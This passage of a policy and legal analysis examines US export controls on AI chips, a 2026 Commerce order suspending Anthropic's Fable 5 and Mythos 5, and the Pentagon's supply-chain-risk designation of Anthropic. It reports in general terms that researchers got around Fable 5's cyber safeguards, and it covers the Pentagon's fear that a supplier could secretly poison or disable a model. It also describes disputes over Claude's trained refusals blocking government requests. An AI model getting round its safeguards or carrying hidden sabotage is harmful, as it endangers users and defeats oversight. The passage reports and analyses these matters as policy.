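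| | Proposed reporting rule, 2024 | AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | ECRA |
| What triggered it | Developing a large model in the United States | Sending closed weights abroad |
| Open-weight models | Covered | Exempt |
| Main duty | Tell the government | Get permission |
| Public comments | Before the rule became final | After publication |

Officials would have learned from the reports how many models were close to the threshold, what those models could do and how well companies guarded them. They would need this information to estimate the benefits of stricter controls, although reporting alone would not have stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model. Critics doubted that a law about defence production allowed the government to demand regular reports on commercial software, but no court considered the question. President Trump revoked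 Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule, and BIS did not take the proposal further.

### Whether the controls have worked

BIS has not published an estimate of how much the controls have slowed China's military or its AI companies. GAO's 2024 review examined how officials wrote and applied the rules and how companies complied, but did not measure the rules' effect on China.

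The best evidence that the controls matter comes from Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Chinese companies' interest in foreign subsidiaries and rented data centres supports this, since they would have less reason to look abroad if they could easily buy equally good chips at home.

The controls have not kept all advanced AI chips out of China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into the country in 2024. The range is wide because people outside the trade know little about it. Companies could also get around the rules legally. DeepSeek trained its model on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2022 limits. BIS banned its export to China in 2023,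 but by then Chinese companies already had large numbers of them.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called the controls a failure because they encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Nvidia has an interest in selling to China, but the argument is sound in principle, because chip controls work best while foreign buyers have no good alternative, and they give those buyers a strong reason to create one. The controls have probably raised the cost of computing power for Chinese companies and delayed some of their work. Neither effect shows that the controls have reduced the military danger BIS cited to justify them.

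### Courts and Congress

No court appears to have ruled on whether the chip rules are lawful. ECRA blocks the ordinary claim that a rule is arbitrary, and companies that depend on BIS for licences have little reason to sue it. The controls have mostly come before judges in smuggling cases. In December 2025, for example, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. BIS also avoided another dispute like Bernstein's, about whether the First Amendment protects computer code, by not controlling published weights.

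The November 2026 rule may be easier to challenge, because a company can still argue that BIS has gone beyond its statute. BIS has made claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals that gave Chinese companies remote access, and Morrison Foerster describes some of those claims as contestable. A company facing penalties over such a deal could point out that BIS had said for years that the EAR did not cover remote computing. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge who reached the question would not have to defer to BIS's new reading of ECRA.

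Congress gave BIS these broad powers in 2018 and has since mostly urged it to use them. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly let BIS control remote access to sensitive technology. The vote suggests that many members thought the existing law was unclear, and a company could cite it to argue that ECRA did not already cover remote access. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, nevertheless welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

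Members of Congress have had less success limiting the administration's freedom to approve sales. In October 2025 the Senate's annual defence bill included a provision that would have made chip companies serve American customers before exporting to China. Congress dropped it from the final bill in December. A month later BIS put a similar condition into its rule on the H200, which officials can change without a vote in Congress.

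## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its two most capable AI models at the time. Both models went offline worldwide that night, three days after their release. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

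The department used an is-informed letter, the kind of private notice that BIS had earlier sent to Nvidia and AMD about their chips. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says that BIS had used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, often before it announced a broader restriction. The letter to Anthropic, by contrast, covered foreign nationals of every country, including those living in the United States.

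### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has extra safeguards that block requests that could aid cyberattacks. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations, for defensive security work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the release and approved it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

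Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic did not mention such a request in either of its two public statements on the order.

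Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination or any "foreign person". The term excludes American citizens and permanent residents but includes Anthropic employees on temporary visas. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was shutting out all users, including Americans.

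Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes a second letter that let listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again to users worldwide the next day.

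The government received promises in exchange. As Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with officials on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes four commitments:

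- early government access to models that push forward capabilities relevant to national security, with Anthropic staff to help with the tests
- rapid warnings to officials about serious ways around the safeguards and about patterns of misuse
- dedicated research teams and a large amount of computing power for joint work with the government
- help in developing a voluntary security standard for the industry.

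The bargain resembles a CFIUS mitigation agreement, although Congress has set deadlines and reporting duties for CFIUS but not for this kind of bargain.

### The reason in the letter and the reported concern

In the letter, Lutnick wrote that the models posed an unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence. He did not mention cybersecurity or Amazon's findings, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. Anthropic, Sacks and later news reports describe a dispute about Fable 5's safeguards.

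The two reasons are compatible, because a foreign intelligence service could exploit weak safeguards as easily as a criminal could. But they call for different remedies. Requiring licences for foreigners would not stop an American criminal from misusing a poorly safeguarded model. Weak safeguards would also be a poor reason to restrict Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and went only to trusted partners. The outcome suggests that safeguards were nevertheless the main concern. Lutnick let trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 first, and cleared Fable 5 for everyone after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards.

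The severity of the problem remains disputed. Sacks said the method could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor flaws, that several weaker models could find the same ones, and that no tester had found a way to unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government published no evidence that would let outsiders check it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, took Anthropic's side in an open letter on 14 June.

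Even so, officials had good reasons to act fast. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and that the public version differs from it only in its safeguards. If those safeguards had failed badly, attackers could have done serious damage in the months it takes to issue an ordinary rule. A temporary suspension is also easier to reverse than an attack on a hospital or a power grid. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said the administration was right to treat advanced cyber capabilities as a security issue, though he also worried about cutting off American companies, allies and defenders.

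The order also led Anthropic to train a new filter within three weeks, which the company says blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process that Congress has set out in law. These points support a fast emergency power, but they do not show that export law provides one or that Commerce needed to suspend both models worldwide.

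### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick relied on a regulation about military intelligence and a section of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) about emerging technologies. The regulation, section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), is titled *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It requires exporters to get a licence if they know that an item is intended for military intelligence in China, Russia, Venezuela or certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced this control in January 2021 through an interim final rule, *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*. The control applies to anything under the EAR, even items that BIS has not listed individually. BIS can also tell a company that a transaction carries an unacceptable risk that the item will be used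 for, or diverted to, military intelligence in those countries.

The section therefore lets Commerce act quickly on an unlisted product. The risk of diversion also gives Commerce some reason to restrict access beyond the named countries, since a Chinese agency could open an account through a company in Singapore. That risk is a much weaker reason to shut out every British researcher and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of section odd and points out that Lutnick never said which military-intelligence uses the models would support.

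The ECRA provision raises a different difficulty. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, the President leads an interagency process to identify technologies essential to national security. Congress required a public comment period in that process, even though it exempted most export rules from notice and comment. The Commerce Secretary can then control a technology "identified" this way, and the text on Justia allows interim controls such as a notice to one company. On the most natural reading, the government must identify the technology before it sends the notice, and it does not appear to have announced doing so for these models. Commerce could answer that interim controls would be useless in an emergency if they had to wait for public comments, but the wording ties them to technology already identified.

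Even if both provisions apply, Commerce can require a licence only for an export, a re-export or a transfer. Anthropic keeps the model weights on servers it controls, so a customer in France who sends a question receives an answer but not the weights. For foreign nationals inside the United States, Commerce must rely on the deemed-export rule, which applies only to a release of technology or source code. Congress has long accepted that rule, but there is a dispute over whether Anthropic "releases" a model by letting someone ask the model questions.

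Past practice suggests that using a model remotely does not release its technology. When BIS defined "release" in 2016, it explained that glancing at an item is not necessarily a release, and that an opportunity to obtain technology is not one, because nothing has been revealed. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. BIS had also left remote use uncontrolled in its positions on cloud computing and in the AI Diffusion Rule, and the House's January vote for the Remote Access Security Act supports this reading.

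The rules on object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, support the same conclusion. Giving object code to a foreign national in the United States is not a deemed export, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce's best counterargument concerns distillation, in which a developer puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of what a model can do, access to the model gives away something more valuable than a single answer. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that if the possibility of reconstructing source code does not make object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make ordinary access one. Distillation also takes far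 more questions than most customers ask, so Commerce could have limited bulk use instead of all use.

Rozenshtein suggests another argument for Commerce. The EAR define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment or software for cyberattacks. An answer containing such information might itself be controlled technology, and the user clearly receives it. Zhang and Henderson make a similar argument about nuclear Restricted Data. This theory could justify controlling some answers, but a foreign customer who asks Fable 5 to translate a contract receives no such information. Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, a point the two sides disputed. Lutnick's letter also applied the licence requirement to the models and did not mention particular answers.

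| What the foreign person receives | Is it an export or a release? | Who a control would affect |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Almost certainly | Mainly foreign employees with access to the weights |
| An answer containing controlled technical information | Arguably | Users who ask for such information |
| Ordinary access to the model | Doubtful | Every foreign user |

Three days after the order, and before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible". That description is fair for a control on the weights, and perhaps for one on dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign use relies on the weakest of the three theories.

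Other laws would not have helped the government much. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers more kinds of transactions, and the Treasury has used it to stop some cloud services to Russia. But the act exempts informational material, and that exemption helped defeat the first TikTok ban. Legion LegalTech, a customer that later sued, argues that the models and their answers are informational material.

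Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought Lutnick had drafted the letter so badly that it might not restrict ordinary access. If he was right, Anthropic could have kept serving its customers, but it had an hour and a half to decide, and Lutnick had threatened criminal penalties. A company in that position will usually comply with a doubtful order, so this one could work for 18 days even without a sound legal basis.

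### What the order cost

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July that no interagency review of the order had taken place and that the rules did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but BIS does not need their agreement to send an is-informed letter. BIS thus used a tool designed for individual transactions to withdraw a product from a large part of the world, with less internal review than one shipment of chips might receive.

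Kessler also said that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. After press reports about Amazon's chief executive, a member of Congress had suggested that it rested on a phone call. When asked whether BIS had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office elsewhere in the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have reached that view only after the order. Without a published evaluation, nobody outside the government can tell what officials knew on 12 June.

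The government has published no estimate of what the order cost, and Executive Order 12866 did not require one for a letter to one company. Users and security professionals described several kinds of loss:

- Defenders could not use the models to find and repair flaws in their own systems. The signers of the open letter, who numbered more than 100 according to AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026), feared that this would help America's adversaries more than it hurt them.
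- Businesses that had built products on the models had to stop or switch. Other developers and their customers also had to consider checking users' nationality, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).
- Allies lost access, including Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models. President Trump refused the British prime minister's request for an exemption.
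- Fable 5 came back with a stricter filter, which Anthropic says blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. The newsletter item *Fable's return and fallout* reports that some users also found basic biology questions blocked.

*The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street, argues that the order also did longer-term harm. It showed foreign governments that Washington could switch off an American model without warning, which gives them a reason to build or buy their own. Some European lawmakers drew that conclusion at the time. Accounts of the 18 days will not include any sales that American companies lose years later as a result.

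A rough break-even calculation would have been possible even in an emergency. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Suppose that 200 million of them each lost one dollar's worth of use, and that the attack officials feared would have cost $10 billion:

Cost of the suspension: 200 million × $1 = $200 million  
Break-even point: $200 million ÷ $10 billion = 2 percentage points

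The order would then have been worthwhile if it cut the probability of such an attack by at least two percentage points. Both figures are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out the harm to defenders and to foreign trust. Foreign availability matters more than either figure. If Anthropic was right that attackers could get the same help from other models, including one with freely available weights, the suspension would have barely reduced the probability. If the safeguards were about to fail more widely, the suspension could have been worthwhile.

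### The request to OpenAI

Some news coverage, including the headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), claimed that the government imposed the same restriction on OpenAI two weeks later. The practical effect was similar at first, but the legal basis differed.

According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed and described the limits as voluntary (Fortune, 2026). It told customers that this was the best route to a wider release within weeks. The administration cleared the model on 7 July after CAISI tested it, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). None of these accounts mentions an is-informed letter or an export licence.

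OpenAI was in a better position than Anthropic. It had not yet released the model to the public, so no customers lost a service they were using, and the request did not single out foreign nationals. But the word "voluntary" needs some qualification, because OpenAI received the request while Fable 5 was still offline, and Tom's Hardware reported that officials had cautioned the company against releasing GPT-5.6 without approval. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate.

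He meant cooperation under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order set up a voluntary system in which developers show their most advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release. R Street notes that it also ruled out compulsory licences for frontier models. The export letter imposed such a licence on one company, and the threat of one probably made it harder for developers to refuse the voluntary system.

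### The Legion lawsuit and the response in Congress

Anthropic, which was already suing the government over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, chose to negotiate with Commerce rather than challenge the order in court. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued over the order in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, and its developers include Canadians who work from Canada and lost access to the model they were building on. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm "existential" and asked the court to cancel the order.

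Under ECRA, Legion has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion argues in its complaint that the order went beyond both ECRA and the emergency powers law and interfered with a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued. No ruling or dismissal had appeared in the public record by early December 2026. The government can now argue that there is nothing left to decide, since federal courts normally rule only on live disputes. Legion could reply that officials should not avoid review by withdrawing an order they can reissue, an option Lutnick expressly kept. If the court accepts the government's argument, the question of whether access to a model is an export will stay open until Commerce issues another order.

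Members of Congress had begun asking the same question before Legion sued. On 18 June, two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed ECRA's interagency and public notice process, what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk, whether unrestricted models had the same capabilities, and whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. They requested answers by 26 June, but the department does not appear to have published any.

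Other reactions did not follow party lines neatly. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order* (2026) reports that Senator Angus King, an independent who votes with the Democrats, was sceptical because of the administration's known hostility to Anthropic. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, withheld judgement because nobody had briefed him. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that BIS was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models, but told a Republican member that more regulation did not necessarily mean more security.

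Later in July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the letter to Lutnick, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow or shut down models that it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The immediate cause of the bill was a security incident at OpenAI, not the export order. But under such a law, officials could act against a dangerous model without first arguing that someone had exported it.

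## The Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts. In March the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws after Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. A federal judge in California struck down one designation in August, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September.

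### Laws against sabotage

A supply-chain-risk designation lets officials exclude a supplier because somebody might tamper with its products. For example, a foreign intelligence service might get a component maker to hide a fault in military radios. Congress gave the Pentagon this power in 2010, in what is now section 3252, because it feared that a global technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gave the heads of federal agencies a similar power in section 4713. The label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

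Under either law, officials must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". But the laws define the risk differently:

| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | The same kinds of sabotage, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
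| What officials can restrict | Supplies for national security systems | An agency's information-technology contracts and subcontracts |
| Notice to the supplier | No advance notice in the statute | Advance notice and a chance to reply, unless the case is urgent |
| Court that heard Anthropic's case | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the only court the law allows |

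The designation's legal effect is narrower than its name suggests. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the California court that the section 3252 designation still allowed military contractors to use Claude for other work and even, under a general licence, to write software for a military system. The commercial effect was broader. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about how dealing with the company might affect them.

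### From usage limits to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can select and attack a target without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military used the model. While they were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

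In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons, and that Congress had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, thought a supplier should have no veto over military decisions. Both positions are reasonable, and customers usually settle such disagreements by buying from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

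On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. He threatened that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger and indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump told every federal agency, on social media, to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal justification followed on Monday 2 March, when Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page memo on the risk. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of it, Michael emailed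 Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Later that week the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. In its brief to the Washington court, Anthropic (2026) said that the case there concerned section 4713 and the California case concerned section 3252. The California lawsuit also challenged the social media orders. The government made the same distinction after losing in California, telling the Washington judges that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

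### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the orders and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By then the government had produced its administrative record, the file of documents behind its decision. Lin called the record "slim" because Michael's memo contained the government's whole rationale.

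The memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. A new version has to replace the old one entirely, and the Pentagon tests each version first. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin observed that many suppliers of defence software could do the same. Only the Pentagon's loss of trust set Anthropic apart, and the memo linked that loss to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

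This link decided the free-speech claim. Once a company shows that its protected speech was a substantial reason for a punishment, the government must prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Lin found that the government had not proved this, noting that the Pentagon had accepted the usage limits for two years and raised a supply-chain risk only after the dispute became public. She concluded that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them.

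Lin also held that the designation exceeded section 3252. In her reading, that law covers hidden sabotage by an adversary, and a supplier that openly argues about contract terms is not an adversary. The Pentagon had also broken its own regulations, which required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who ran research and engineering, wrote it instead while he was negotiating the contract.

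On due process, Lin relied on *Ralls*, the wind-farm case, and on a ruling about the Chinese sensor maker Hesai that the Washington appeals court had issued nine days earlier. The Pentagon had put Hesai on a list of Chinese military companies, and the court held that Hesai should first have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond. Lin saw no urgency that could justify giving Anthropic less process.

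Lin's decision left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and to end its contracts by lawful means. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, had been less sympathetic from the start, declining on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of managing the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war.

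The 2018 law requires judges to set aside an exclusion that is arbitrary, unconstitutional, beyond statutory authority, procedurally improper or without substantial support in the record, which can include classified material. This standard resembles ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act. The law's text therefore gave the Pentagon no special immunity, and most of the deference came from how the judges applied the standard.

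In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems created a risk covered by the law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion of 25 September, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The majority relied on three pieces of evidence. First, Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude to prevent actions the company does not want it to take. Second, those restrictions had blocked requests from government users more than once. Third, there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas military operation, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

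It was therefore enough for the majority that Anthropic shapes the model before delivery, without a finding that the company could access it afterward. The opinion describes in detail how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution, and quotes Amodei on giving it an "identity, character, values, and personality". In the only outside brief supporting the government, the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) had similarly argued that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic, including one from Alan Rozenshtein.

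Katsas and Rao also rejected the constitutional claims. They held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. They also held that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by promptly explaining its decision and then letting Anthropic contest it. The due process holding is hard to reconcile with the court's ruling for Hesai a month earlier, though section 4713's exception for urgent cases may explain the difference.

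Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026), in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*, reported. Her dissent turned on the statutory definition of a supply-chain risk, which she thought did not cover Anthropic. (The summary by Clearinghouse has her saying that it did, but that would have been a reason to join the majority.)

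The definition is the weakest part of the majority's case. Section 4713 lists sabotage, malicious functions and data theft before it mentions people who "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judges often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the examples before it, which here all suggest hostile or underhand conduct. Anthropic, by contrast, openly told the Pentagon what it would not allow. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when the statute's wording suggests a different kind of threat. The majority's best answer is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law has "an adversary", which suggests Congress wanted a broader power.

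### How far the courts deferred

The two courts considered many of the same facts:

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | Section 3252 designation and the social media orders | Section 4713 designation |
| Anthropic's influence over Claude | It cannot reach installed models, and the Pentagon tests new ones | It trains restrictions into the model before delivery |
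| Blocked government requests | CDC was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem | Proof that the restrictions can stop government work |
| Question about a military operation | One executive asked about it, and Amodei then confirmed that Anthropic had no objection | A reason to doubt that Claude would perform as needed |
| Reason for the exclusion | Punishment for public criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term |
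| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, 2–1 |

The courts disagreed partly because the statutes differ. Section 3252 uses the word "adversary", so Lin could insist on evidence of one. Her case also directly involved the President's insults and Hegseth's attempt to ban all business with Anthropic, a ban the government conceded no law authorised. The courts also differed on deference. Lin accepted that the government deserves deference on national security, but checked whether its stated reasons matched its conduct. She found it implausible that officials who feared sabotage would keep negotiating a contract, or later discuss using Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work. The Washington majority mainly asked whether the Pentagon had enough evidence for its prediction, and treated weighing the risks of a new technology as Hegseth's responsibility.

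The Washington ruling could affect other AI companies, because all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, warns that the decision widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. The concern is fair, although the majority also relied on actual refusals and on a dispute during a military operation, which other companies may not have had.

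The rulings are a weaker guide to how judges would treat a rule on dangerous AI. The Pentagon was acting as a customer, and governments have wide freedom to choose their suppliers, whereas a safety rule would restrict what a company could sell to anyone. The Pentagon also objected that Claude might refuse to do enough, not that it was too capable to release. The Washington case shows that two appeals judges would accept a prediction about an AI developer's future conduct without evidence that the developer planned any harm, at least in wartime and for the military's own systems.

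### Costs and less intrusive measures

Nobody in the government appears to have estimated what the designations would cost, and Executive Order 12866 again did not require an estimate. The closest substitute was the duty to consider less intrusive measures. In the section 3252 case, Lin found only boilerplate statements that no such measures were available, and no sign that officials had considered any.

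Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion is about twenty times the yearly value of its $200 million agreement with the Pentagon, so most of the loss would have come from other customers. The estimate is the company's own and assumes that the government-wide ban and the ban on dealing with contractors stayed in force, which they did not. The country would have lost less than Anthropic, because much of the revenue would have gone to competitors such as OpenAI. The national loss would mainly have been the cost of replacing Claude and the disadvantages of using a model customers liked less. Trade associations described cancelled contracts and members that had to rebuild products for the military.

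A useful analysis would have compared the designation with not buying Claude. If ending the Pentagon's own contracts removed 90% of the risk, only the remaining 10% could justify the extra harm of a designation. The government argued that it needed the designation because Claude could still enter military systems through subcontractors. However, Michael's memo did not mention this problem, and Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already restrict many subcontracts with excluded companies.

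### Congress and the appeals

Congress had tried to guard against misuse of section 3252 by requiring the Pentagon to tell congressional committees which milder measures it had considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that left this out. The government argued that the omission was harmless because the committees did not ask for more information. Judge Lin disagreed, because nobody could know what Congress would have done with a proper explanation. The requirement had an effect only because Anthropic sued and Lin enforced it.

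On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the section 4713 case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the advance notice the law requires (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, but that is a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare.

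Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was also expected to appeal the California ruling. The government had already challenged Lin's March injunction in the Ninth Circuit, where both sides agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. Because the two designations rest on different laws, the Ninth Circuit could agree with Lin about section 3252 without contradicting the D.C. Circuit. In that case, the Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its systems under section 4713.

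## What the seven cases share and where they differ

In all seven cases, officials named a serious danger, but the public record contains no official estimate of how much any of the controls would reduce it.

| Case | What it controls | Stated threat | Legal source | Economic analysis | Strongest court check | Strongest check by Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear secrecy | Information | Other countries building the bomb | Atomic Energy Act | None found | None; a judge enforced the Act in 1979 | 1954 Act gave companies access to data |
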